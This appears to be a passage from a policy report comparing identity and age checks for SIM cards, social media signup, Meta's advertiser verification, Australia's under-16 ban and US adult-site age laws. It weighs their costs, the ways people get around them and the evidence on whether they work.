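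The mobile wallet rule also gives operators a commercial reason to want accurate names, because a false name could expose them to fraud. It's uncertain how much this affected operators in Pakistan, since the law required the check anyway.

Fingerprints show who registered a card, but that person can give or sell it to somebody else. Pakistan's Supreme Court restricted this by allowing no more than five cards per person. Fingerprint scanners can also reject honest customers. When Bangladesh introduced a similar system in 2016, about 10% of matches failed. Construction workers often have fingerprints too worn to read.

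### What registration costs honest users

In the GSMA's seven-country survey, 14% of adults had no national identity card and 3% had no official identity document. Among SIM users with official identification, 82% had a SIM card in their own name, compared with 36% of those without. Women were 18% less likely than men to have a SIM card in their own name. People who use someone else's SIM card often can't use it to open a mobile wallet or receive government payments.

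Chad lets people without identity documents register a SIM if someone with documents vouches for them, but the sponsor has to provide a photocopy of their own. Outside the cities, only about 1% of people have electricity, and photocopiers are even rarer. The government didn't intend to exclude anyone, according to GSMA, and the photocopy adds little that a written document number wouldn't.

During the pandemic, governments in at least 11 countries relaxed identity requirements for mobile services. Jordan let people open mobile wallets remotely with simpler checks, and the number of mobile money customers grew from 600,000 to more than a million in 2020. Easier sign-up can't explain all of that growth, though, because Jordan also paid aid and salaries into the wallets while lockdowns kept people at home.

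Everyone who registers also loses some privacy. The Philippine critic Mirandilla-Santos told Philstar (2022) that registration could endanger whistleblowers by making phone users easier to trace. In 2021, 37% of the countries with compulsory registration had no comprehensive data protection or privacy law. Even a well-meaning government may not keep the data safe. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* describes a hacker's post offering 1.3 billion Indonesian registration records, including names, phone numbers and national identity numbers. Criminals can use such records to impersonate people, so a leak may cause some of the fraud that registration is supposed to prevent.

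### Does registration reduce crime?

Philippine police say compulsory SIM registration works. According to the Inquirer's *PNP*, the country had about 120 million mobile users, 95% of them prepaid, when it passed a registration law in 2022. Operators deactivated unregistered cards en masse in mid-2023. The following January, the police announced a 42.9% reduction in cybercrime and called it a direct result of registration (Manila Bulletin's *SIM registration works, PNP records 42.9% reduction in cybercrime after full implementation* (2024)).

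The police recorded 14,893 cases from January to July and 6,385 from August to December. The second number is 42.9% of the first, so the total fell by 57%, but the second period was two months shorter. Cases per month fell from about 2,128 to 1,277, or by 40%, which is close to the announced figure only by accident.

A 40% fall is large, and cutting off millions of anonymous cards could well have disrupted scammers for a while. But the comparison doesn't show whether cybercrime was already falling, or how it usually changes in the second half of the year. It also counts only cases that reached the police unit.

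In September 2023, the National Bureau of Investigation told a Senate hearing that registration systems had accepted obviously fake credentials, according to Daily Tribune's *Why scams run rings around SIM registration*. The same commentary says that scams continue and some scammers now address their victims by name. It argues that fraud often moves to messaging apps and overseas call centres, which SIM laws barely reach. These reports can't show whether the law increased or reduced scams.

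Tanzania passed its registration law in 2010, and recorded offences rose by 23.1% between 2015 and 2016, from 519,203 to 639,274. This includes all kinds of crime, and the police attributed the rise to social and economic factors. A former police spokesman nevertheless told The Citizen that the increase in reported incidents was evidence that registration worked. Such counts can't show whether registration works if a fall in the Philippines and a rise in Tanzania are both taken as success.

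The most widely repeated statement on the other side comes from the GSMA, which said there was no evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime (GSMA, 2013). In 2016 it said there was "no empirical evidence" of a direct link, and it still uses similar wording to argue that governments should not require registration. Under compulsory registration, the GSMA's members pay for equipment and staff and lose revenue when they disconnect customers, so the GSMA would have little reason to look for a benefit.

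Repetition makes the statement seem better supported than it is, since Privacy International and the Daily Tribune both cite the GSMA for it. ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, offers more independent support and goes further, finding no evidence that registration helps law enforcement or counter-terrorism either. But a lack of good studies doesn't show that registration has no effect. It could prevent a modest number of crimes without anyone having measured them.

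Total crime is also a poor test of SIM registration, which mainly gives investigators a record to search. Before the Philippine law, investigators complained that they couldn't solve cases because they couldn't trace the phones' owners. A register could help them solve many cases without reducing crime, or it could mislead them often enough to waste more time than it saves. A better test would be how often a registered name leads investigators to the right person, and how often it leads them to someone whose identity the criminal borrowed or stole. The Philippine police figures don't cover either rate.

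Mexico's staggered deadlines offer an unusually good chance to study registration's effect on crime, because the last digit of a phone number should have nothing to do with whether its owner is a criminal. Researchers could compare reports of fraudulent or threatening calls from numbers ending in 7 and numbers ending in 9, before and after the first group's deadline. Some criminals might simply move to numbers with later deadlines, which would make registration look more effective than it was. The comparison would also stop working after 31 December, when the last group has to register.

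## Why do social media companies keep signup easy?

The strongest evidence of identity that a social network asks a new user for is often a phone number, which SIM registration laws try to tie to a name. The companies would lose users and advertisers if their checks were stricter, while other people bear most of the harm from fake accounts. Meta's staff worked out what it would lose by checking every advertiser, and the company decided to check them all only where the law requires it. Australia has required platforms to keep out children under 16 since December 2025, but most children who had accounts before then still had one three months later.

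### What a lost user costs

When a social network loses an applicant, it loses the money it would have made from that person, as a bank would, but it also becomes less useful to everyone who wanted to reach them. If an identity check puts off 100 of the 1,000 people who would have joined a network, the number of pairs who could contact each other falls by 19%, from 499,500 to 404,550. The real loss is probably smaller, since most people only want to reach a few dozen others, but someone whose friends don't join may not join either.

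A teenager whose friends all use Instagram will put up with a harder signup to join it than to join an app nobody has heard of. The biggest networks are therefore the least likely to lose users by adding a safety check, and newcomers have the strongest reason to avoid one.

Joining is free, so people often start signing up out of mild curiosity and give up easily. Investors also watch user numbers, especially at young companies that don't earn much yet. A strict signup check lowers those numbers by putting off honest people and keeping out fake accounts that would otherwise count as growth.

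### The price of a fake account

An email address is free, so asking for one hardly slows down a person who wants thousands of accounts. *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026) draws on interviews, conducted for the British regulator Ofcom, with people who have worked on fraud at large platforms. They said a code sent by text message costs the platform about half a cent and an identity document check about a dollar. For 100 million signups, that would be $500,000 for the codes and $100 million for the document checks. A selfie check asks more of the user than a text code but less than a document check, because it requires a face but no papers. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 faces, or software that can fake them.

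Phone codes are the only one of these checks with a good public price list. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks companies that keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and sell the codes sent to them. Its researchers found 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and took prices from four or five of those. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The index averages these prices, giving more weight to those with more stock. When it launched in 2024, it covered 546 platforms, including online banks, crypto exchanges and OpenAI.

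These are the average prices of one verification in the year to July 2025, as the University of Cambridge reported them:

| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

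The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. So SIM rules seem to make fake accounts more expensive, though their effect on crime is unclear. But a buyer can usually avoid a high price by choosing an account registered in another country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered, so Japan's rules do little to protect Japanese Facebook users.

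WhatsApp and Telegram are different because other users can see the phone number, including its country code, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns were buying the WhatsApp and Telegram accounts, though they couldn't see who the buyers were.

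A cheap account may not work. The researchers succeeded in verifying fake American Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. Even if a buyer paid for every failure, a 21% success rate would only multiply the cost by about five. Platforms may also delete the account later, which the price doesn't reflect.

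Higher prices would mainly deter people who earn very little from each account, such as spammers. An influence campaign may need only a few hundred accounts. At the Japanese price, 1,000 accounts would cost less than $5,000, which a government can easily afford.

### What happened when wikis required accounts

Wikis, websites that their readers write and edit, provide a rare measurement of how many honest people a very light check puts off. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis on the commercial host Wikia, now Fandom, that had let anyone edit and then began to require an account, which didn't have to use a real name. The change was sudden, and they found no sign that the wikis had announced it in advance. They compared the eight weeks before the change with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's existing trend.

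An edit counted as low quality if another user later undid it completely. In a typical wiki, such edits fell 77%, from 44 a week to 10. Edits that nobody undid fell 34%, from 617 to 409, so the wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. Another measure, based on how long added words survived later editing, fell 44%.

People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, although the rule only required them to log in. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that edits by strangers, including poor ones, prompt regular members to correct or extend them. Part of the decline may not be a real loss, because undoing vandalism also counts as a lasting edit. But if each bad edit needed one repair, having fewer repairs to make would explain only about 34 of the 208 missing edits.

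The results varied a lot. Lasting edits rose in 50 of the wikis. New accounts rose by 22% on average but fell in more wikis than they rose in, so a few large increases may have driven the average. The administrators also chose when to make the change. If they acted during a wave of vandalism, some of the fall in bad edits would have happened anyway.

Six good edits are a lot to lose to prevent one bad edit that a volunteer can undo in seconds, but losing them could be justified if it stopped an advertisement for a fake investment.

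### Meta's decision on advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has considered universal advertiser verification, which would require everyone to pass an identity check before advertising. Meta has required this check for American political ads since 2018, after Russian advertisers posed as Americans in the 2016 election. For most ads, a buyer needs only a user account, which takes an email address or phone number and a name and birth date that Meta may not verify. A banned advertiser can open another account.

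Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026, first published December 2025) cites internal documents in which Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to implement, and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. A 4.8% loss on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion would be about $7.9 billion a year. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Meta managers also worried about losing sales of a verification badge for businesses that costs up to $349.99 a month.

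Meta could have introduced the check in any country within six weeks, so technical difficulty was not the obstacle. Staff also believed that it worked, writing in November 2024 that KYC policies were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". In a 2022 analysis, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, though many products in the last group may have been legal.

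Meta chose a "reactive only" stance, which meant lobbying against universal advertiser verification and accepting it only where lawmakers imposed it. Reuters describes a "playbook" for countries considering such a law. About a year before a law, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme and ask for time for it to work. Six months later it would verify "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory for all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

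The playbook also drew on Meta's experience in Japan, where regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public ad library. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams but also made the remaining problem look smaller to anyone using those searches. Japan did not introduce the verification rule that Meta had feared.

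In the two-provider example, a company had its own reason to check customers if the dangerous ones cost it money. Meta, by contrast, earns money from dangerous advertisers. Reuters had earlier reported that ads Meta considers at high risk of being scams bring in as much as $7 billion a year. Meta also escapes a penalty that many businesses face, the fee a payment processor charges the seller when a customer disputes a purchase. As Gurley and Allen note, a platform pays such a fee only if an advertiser disputes the price of an ad, so it pays nothing when a victim disputes a payment to a scammer.

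The $7 billion is close to the $7.9 billion that Meta might lose by verifying advertisers, but it's unclear how much the two overlap. Some scammers would pass an identity check, and many unverified advertisers are honest.

### Taiwan's rule and the ads that moved

Taiwan and Singapore are among the few places that have made universal verification compulsory. Taiwan's 2023 law covered only financial advertisers, and the government gave Meta more time when it asked. Dissatisfied with the result, the government extended the rule to all advertisers in 2024 and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta complied. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of larger fines seems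 to have been the main reason it complied.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. The Taiwanese government reports much larger falls: 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But its figures cover only those two kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also started scanning ads with AI and collecting reports from the public. The 29% is probably a better guide to the effect of verification alone, at least at first.

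Some of the scam ads went to other countries. Advertisers on Meta's platforms can target several countries at once, and if Meta blocks their ads in Taiwan, its system shows them more often in the other countries. According to one document from March 2025, this rerouted the revenue, and the same "would go for harm as well". The scammers didn't have to find another provider or even change their ads. Reuters reports that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue this way, but doesn't give a figure for how many ads moved.

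Rerouting also made Taiwan's rule cheaper for Meta to obey. With universal verification, Meta couldn't reroute the blocked ads, so it would lose more than it did by complying in a few small markets. Staff recognised that a country receiving more scams might introduce its own rule. They considered adopting universal verification voluntarily, partly to control the timetable, and planned to announce it in the first half of 2025. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents don't include the reasons.

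Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputes that the company tried to stall or weaken regulation. He says verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". He also says the searches in Japan weren't misleading, since Meta removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the library. According to Stone, user reports of scams fell by 50% in a year, and 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified, up from 55% in 2024. If so, Meta has been verifying more of its business without committing to verify every advertiser. The fall in user reports is weaker evidence, since people may stop reporting scams if they think nothing will happen.

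### Why did Google verify its advertisers?

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's 70% is a share of revenue, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Large advertisers bring in more money and are probably more likely to have been verified, so Meta may have verified much less than 70% of its advertisers.

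Google's reasons are harder to establish than Meta's, because no similar internal documents are public. One plausible reason is that fraud makes people trust a platform less and then use it less, which several of the people Gurley and Allen interviewed said executives had found. This may matter more to a search engine, where someone looking for a bank or a plumber could click on an ad and hand over money within minutes. Google could also spread the cost of the check by introducing it over several years, and may have expected regulators to demand it eventually. But most of these reasons apply to Meta too, so they don't fully explain why the companies chose differently.

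Competition doesn't explain Meta's choice very well either. Google, its best-known rival in online advertising, had adopted the stricter check first, so an honest advertiser who left Meta to avoid verification would have faced it at Google too. Meta's staff complained that Google's policy was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations", which suggests that Google was pushing standards up. Meta would have had a financial reason to avoid verification even without competitors. Smaller platforms with easy signup may still have added to the pressure, but the documents Reuters describes contain little about them.

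Google hasn't always supported compulsory verification. In Hong Kong, Google and Meta both signed a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist wrote that regulators had relaxed rules that would have forced verification of financial advertisers, and described the companies as a "united front". Google says it joined of its own accord because it thought the charter would benefit customers.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

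Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. It doesn't punish children or their parents. eSafety, the online safety regulator, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that they had blocked another 300,000 by March 2026.

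Account removals are a poor measure of success because one child can have several accounts, including forgotten ones, and can open more. The best measurements come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because people can watch YouTube and some other services without logging in. About seven in ten children who had an account before the ban still had one.

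Half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to prove their age. Another 37.1% said their account already listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN to appear to be in another country. Children could give more than one reason, but most apparently had little need for complicated workarounds.

Some platforms seem to have complied with Australia's social media ban in form only, using age checks that screen out only children who give up. JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026) describes eSafety's complaint that platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed.

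Later studies also suggest that Australia's under-16 ban has had limited effect. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 surveyed in July 2026 had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and its higher rate of account holding partly reflects the teenagers' age. A larger study in the *BMJ* surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after, and the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) describes the early effect as limited.

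It's less clear whether the ban has made children better off. *Australia social media ban* (2026), a press release from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), reports that most parents and children saw benefits for children's mental health. In eSafety's survey, however, 65.4% of children thought the restrictions had not affected them.

Every restricted platform faces the same law, but one that enforces it strictly can lose teenagers to one that doesn't. Meta makes roughly this complaint, saying that platforms are not removing teenagers consistently, and wants app stores or phone operating systems to supply a single age signal, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would remove the advantage of lax enforcement, but it would also make companies such as Apple and Google do the checking. In eSafety's survey, the share of children with accounts fell by 9.9 percentage points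 on YouTube, 6.5 on TikTok and 5.3 on Snapchat. The falls on Meta's Instagram and Facebook were 2.3 and 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

There are also early signs that children are shifting to services outside the ban. The share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. eSafety cautions that the changes in children's use of individual social media platforms could be ordinary fluctuation.

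Australia's government has responded by doubling the maximum fine to A$109.2 million (about US$76 million) and giving eSafety power to demand documents and question employees, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. In that October interview, the communications minister said eSafety was preparing a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but it had not yet filed one. At its 2024 rate, Meta takes in US$76 million in about four hours. Taiwan's threat was more frightening because the fines for each ad could add up to more than Meta earned there.

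### The case for keeping signup open

Some people have good reasons to hide who they are. A woman who has left a violent husband may want to talk to friends without him finding her, and a gay teenager may want advice that his family would punish him for seeking. A platform could verify their names privately and let them post under pseudonyms. That would protect them from other users, but not from a government that demands the records, a dishonest employee or a hacker. The leak of Indonesian SIM registration records shows how large a breach can be.

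Privacy also matters to people with nothing in particular to fear. Gurley and Allen report that some users won't share a phone number, and that honest advertisers may leave rather than prove their identity, because they distrust how platforms handle data. An age rule can affect adults too, since a platform that can't tell who is under 16 may have to ask everyone. Age checks on adult websites raise the same problem. Meta tries to ask fewer people by having AI scan posts and captions for clues to age, such as birthday parties and school grades. This spares many adults a document check, but it requires inspecting what people write.

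A document check would also shut out people without papers, as SIM registration does. In many places people use social networks to find work, sell goods and keep in touch with relatives abroad, so losing access can be serious, even if it may sound minor next to losing a bank account.

Wikipedia has kept unregistered editing despite repeated proposals to end it. Its leaders refused to require real identities or even consistent pseudonyms during a series of crises over defamation, although by some estimates up to 97% of vandalism comes from unregistered editors. The wiki study lends that choice some support, at least where volunteers can quickly undo the damage.

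These arguments are much weaker for advertisers. Someone hiding from a violent husband may need an account, but she rarely needs to advertise to thousands of strangers. A platform could therefore leave ordinary signup open and check identities only when someone wants to advertise. It would still need a way to admit small traders who have no identity documents.

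## How many users switch to a service that does not check?

Pornhub, the largest adult website, has blocked visitors from most American states that require age checks. In the two months after a block, adults spent about 10% less time on the leading adult sites overall. Of the time they had spent on sites that restricted access, about a fifth moved to sites that didn't and another fifth disappeared. The remaining three-fifths or so stayed on the restricted sites, apparently because many users hid their location.

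### Why adult websites are a good test

It's usually hard to find out where people go when a check deters them. Meta knew that scam advertisements blocked in Taiwan were reaching other countries, for example, but no published data show how many. Adult websites offer better evidence because 25 US states adopted similar age-verification laws at different times, starting with Louisiana in January 2023.

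The laws mostly cover sites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is no longer enough, so a visitor may have to upload an identity document, give credit card details or let software estimate their age from their face. A site that ignores Louisiana's law risks a fine of up to $5,000 a day.

In most of these states, Pornhub blocked everyone, including adults. Louisiana is an exception because Pornhub checks ages there through another company. Pornhub's two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and kept operating without age checks. All three sites offer large libraries of free videos, so users can switch in seconds.

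In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suggest that Pornhub restricted access because it was better known, had already faced scrutiny for hosting child pornography and wanted to lead the industry's legal fight. XVideos and XNXX, which are Czech-owned, were subject to the same fines but relied on the difficulty of enforcing a state law against a foreign company.

### Where the time went

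Brown and colleagues used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024. The records came from Comscore, which pays people to install software that tracks the websites they visit. Comscore knows roughly where each device's owner lives, so it still records a Texan's visit as Texan if they use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

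A simple comparison of viewing before and after a block could mistake a seasonal dip for an effect of the law. The staggered dates help to avoid this. Pornhub blocked Virginia in June 2023 but didn't block Oklahoma until November 2024, so Oklahoma shows what might have happened in Virginia that summer without a block. The researchers made this kind of comparison for 15 states, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after. (For Louisiana, they used the date the law took effect.)

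Weekly time on Pornhub fell by 54%, from 1.4 to 0.64 minutes per device. These averages are low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Time on XVideos rose by about a third, and time on XNXX by about a fifth.

The researchers then sorted the 25 most-used adult sites by whether they restricted access in states with these laws:

| What happened to earlier viewing | Of every 100 hours | Of the 50 restricted hours |
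|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never complied | 50 | – |
| Continued on complying sites (circumvention) | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to non-complying sites (substitution) | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

So half of all viewing was on sites that ignored the laws, and people could continue that viewing without doing anything. Non-complying sites gained only half of the 20 hours that complying sites lost. In the two-provider example, by contrast, everyone who disliked the check moved to the rival.

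Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 adult sites outside the top 25, although critics worry that age checks push people towards more dangerous sites.

### How reliable is the 60%?

Brown and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone was using a VPN, and they counted all the time that remained on complying sites as circumvention. This probably overstates circumvention, because some complying sites other than Pornhub let in adults who pass an age check, and the researchers counted these adults as circumventing the check. Their figures imply that complying sites other than Pornhub, which together lost only about 22% of their viewing, accounted for more than half of the remaining time. They consider the problem unimportant because Pornhub accounted for "the vast majority" of time on complying sites, but their figures put its share at only 59%.

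They also identified complying sites partly by visiting them in May 2026, although the browsing data end in December 2024. They could therefore have counted a site that introduced checks in 2025 as restricted when anyone could still open it. The 46% of viewing that continued on Pornhub is a safer estimate of circumvention, though it may include people who opened the site and saw only a notice about the block.

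The results also measure hours of use rather than numbers of users. Among devices that visited adult sites, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds. The totals therefore mostly reflect heavy users, who have more reason to set up a VPN. Many occasional visitors could have switched or given up without changing the totals much.

The sample also differs from ordinary viewers. Computers made up 87% of the devices, whereas Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile. Comscore doesn't record private browsing, which many people may use for adult sites. The follow-up was also short. Time on all adult sites fell by about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second, so the effect may still have been changing when the follow-up ended.

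The panel includes only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children. Adults under 25 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But viewing on computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, perhaps because children had been doing some of it. The evidence about minors is therefore mixed. The 10 hours of viewing that stopped would have been lawful for adults, so they are better evidence of the law's side effects than of its success.

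Pornhub's response was also more drastic than an age check, because in most states adults couldn't get in by proving their age. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues observed how 1,635 adults responded to different checks on R-rated content. Almost everyone (99%) completed a tick-box check, but only 23% to 27% completed one that required government identification. An identity check may therefore drive away most of the people a block would. But the participants may have cared less about the content than regular visitors to a favourite site do, so fewer people might abandon a check on a real site.

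### Why the search data look different

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using Google searches. The researchers used states without a law to estimate what searches in each state with one would have been otherwise. Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than this estimate and searches for XVideos were 48% higher. Searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

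A 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and a 48% rise in searches for XVideos don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. The data come from Google Trends, which doesn't publish the number of searches. It scores each term from 0 to 100, where 100 is that term's own busiest week. If people in a state searched for Pornhub 1,000 times a week and XVideos 400 times, the fall would remove 510 searches and the rise would add only 192. If XVideos had also started with 1,000 searches, the rise would have added 480.

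Google Trends also locates people by their internet connection. If a Texan uses a VPN that connects through Chicago, their searches count as coming from Illinois, so circumvention can look like a loss of interest in Pornhub. According to the Phoenix Center, searches for "VPN" rose 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. Neither increase shows how much viewing took place through VPNs, since someone may search for a VPN once and then use it for months.

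The search data can still show the direction and timing of changes. In the draft *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) report that searches for the two sites closely tracked outside estimates of their traffic. They chose their main method before running the analysis and got similar results from 3,200 variations of it. The timing also fits in Texas, where the law was due to take effect in September 2023 but lawsuits delayed it. Searches for Pornhub fell only after the site left the state in March 2024, about two weeks after Texas sued its owner, Aylo.

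Lang's group thinks viewing probably fell overall, but search data can't establish this, especially as searches for "porn" rose by 4%. Site visits are better evidence. Brown and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Agarwal and others that used traffic data from five states with laws and ten without. It also found that people switched to non-complying sites, and that total visits to 24 popular sites fell.

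Madio and others studied a case that did not involve an age-verification law. After a *New York Times* article about child pornography, Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders. Some viewing then moved to its competitors, although visitors faced no new step. They probably left because there were fewer videos to choose from, so a company can lose users over a safety measure that adds no onboarding friction for them.

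In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the people whom a site had asked to verify their age said they had found a way around the check. The most common method was moving to a site with laxer rules, at 45%, compared with 22% for VPNs. Survey answers are weaker evidence than browsing records because people may not remember or admit what they did. But the survey counts people and the panel counts hours, so they could both be right if many light users switch and heavy users set up VPNs.

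### When a law reaches only some suppliers

Total viewing on the leading sites fell by about 10%, while the non-complying sites' share rose from 49% to 66%. The laws therefore changed where people watched more than how much they watched. They also rewarded non-compliance, since XVideos, which did not comply, gained about a third more viewing time in these states.

How far this applies elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. Adult videos are unusually easy to replace because they are free and viewers rarely need an account. Someone who leaves a social network may lose contact with friends, so fewer people are likely to switch. People who want to avoid verification by an AI service could use an open-weight model instead, but only for tasks that such models do well enough.

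How many people circumvent a check also depends on their alternatives. Few Australian children needed a VPN to get round the under-16 social media ban, probably because many platforms hadn't asked their age.

Still, those 10 hours of viewing stopped instead of moving to free sites without checks, so a check can have some effect even when alternatives are easy to reach. Some people apparently don't care enough about a service to look for another one. A check may deter casual misuse for the same reason, but a determined criminal probably has more patience than someone looking for a video.

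### Enforcement since 2025

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law, which made similar laws in other states harder to challenge. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since found age-verification services on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, and on more than 500 in New York, which has no such law. Some companies therefore seem to have extended their checks beyond the states that require them. Compliance among adult sites was still low, though the researchers' software may have missed some checks.

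Florida sued the companies behind XVideos and XNXX in August 2025. According to the Florida Attorney General, they had made no changes after the state wrote to two of them in April. The state wants fines and a court order making the owners give up both domain names (Orlando Weekly). Both sites were still operating without age checks when Brown and colleagues published their study in June 2026.

Texas has gone further with a different site. McGrady (2026) reports in *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance* that the state's attorney general says he won a ruling that locked the domain name of Motherless.com. Losing its domain name could hurt a foreign company even if it never pays an American fine, although the company could reopen under another name.

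Efforts to stop circumvention have been less successful. Indiana sued Aylo after investigators opened Pornhub through a Chicago VPN connection. A judge dismissed the case in November 2026, ruling that the law included no "duty to defeat VPN circumvention" (XBIZ's *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification* (2026)). Utah's law makes sites liable for minors who hide their location, but a federal court has blocked that part for now. Aylo wants phones and computers to verify age instead. That could work even with a VPN, but it wouldn't stop people from switching to sites that ignore the device's age signal.

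The European Union may have more power over XVideos and XNXX because their parent company is based there. In March 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that both sites, along with Pornhub and Stripchat, had failed to protect children. They could be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (The Star's *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026)). In June, the EU's top court ruled that France may require age checks from sites based in other member states (Reuters' *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026)). The operator of XVideos had challenged the French rules (Köver's *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen* (2026)).

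By late November the large sites were negotiating with the Commission to avoid bigger fines, as Urfi (2026) reports in *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*. A settlement that brought in age checks across Europe wouldn't necessarily change what Americans see. If XVideos and XNXX started checking ages in the United States, viewers would lose their two main alternatives to Pornhub. More might then stop watching, but more might also learn to use a VPN.

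## What separates the checks that lasted from those that did not?

Safety checks lasted where they drove away few customers, or where an outsider could test them and impose a penalty larger than the gain from weakening them. When companies had only a legal duty, they often complied in name only. Companies that make DNA to order partly fit this pattern. Several large ones have checked their customers since at least 2009 without being legally required to, but most of the world's known suppliers show no public sign of screening.

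### The four cases compared

| | Banks | Gun dealers | SIM cards | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the law require the check?** | Yes | Yes, but in most states dealers need not wait for a late result | Yes, in most countries | Rarely; Taiwan (advertisers) and Australia (under-16s) are exceptions |
| **Does the law cover close substitutes?** | Yes, other banks | Not private sales in many states | Yes, other operators, but not messaging apps | Only in part; scam ads moved abroad and some services are exempt |
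| **Who does the check, and how do they earn money?** | The bank, from its customers | The dealer, from the sale, though the FBI judges the buyer | Often a reseller, on commission | The platform, mostly from advertising |
| **Who bears the harm?** | Mostly outsiders; banks absorb some fraud | Outsiders | Outsiders | Users and outsiders |
| **Can an outsider see whether it works?** | Only by examining the bank's records | Partly, through rare inspections | Rarely | Partly, through surveys and public ads |
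| **What became of it?** | Monzo weakened it, then restored it under pressure | It survived; some chains also wait for late results | Many records are unreliable; Pakistan's improved | Signup stayed easy; Taiwan got Meta to verify advertisers |

Monzo and many mobile operators had a legal duty and still did parts of the check badly. Walmart, on the other hand, waits for late background checks that federal law lets it ignore. A company may keep a check for its own reasons, because few customers mind it or because it keeps out people who would cost the company money. Otherwise, the check seems to need a law that meets three conditions:

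1. The law covers the sellers that customers would switch to.
2. Whoever earns money from the sale does not decide whether the customer passes.
3. Somebody outside the company can test the check, and the penalty for failing is larger than what the company gains by being lax.

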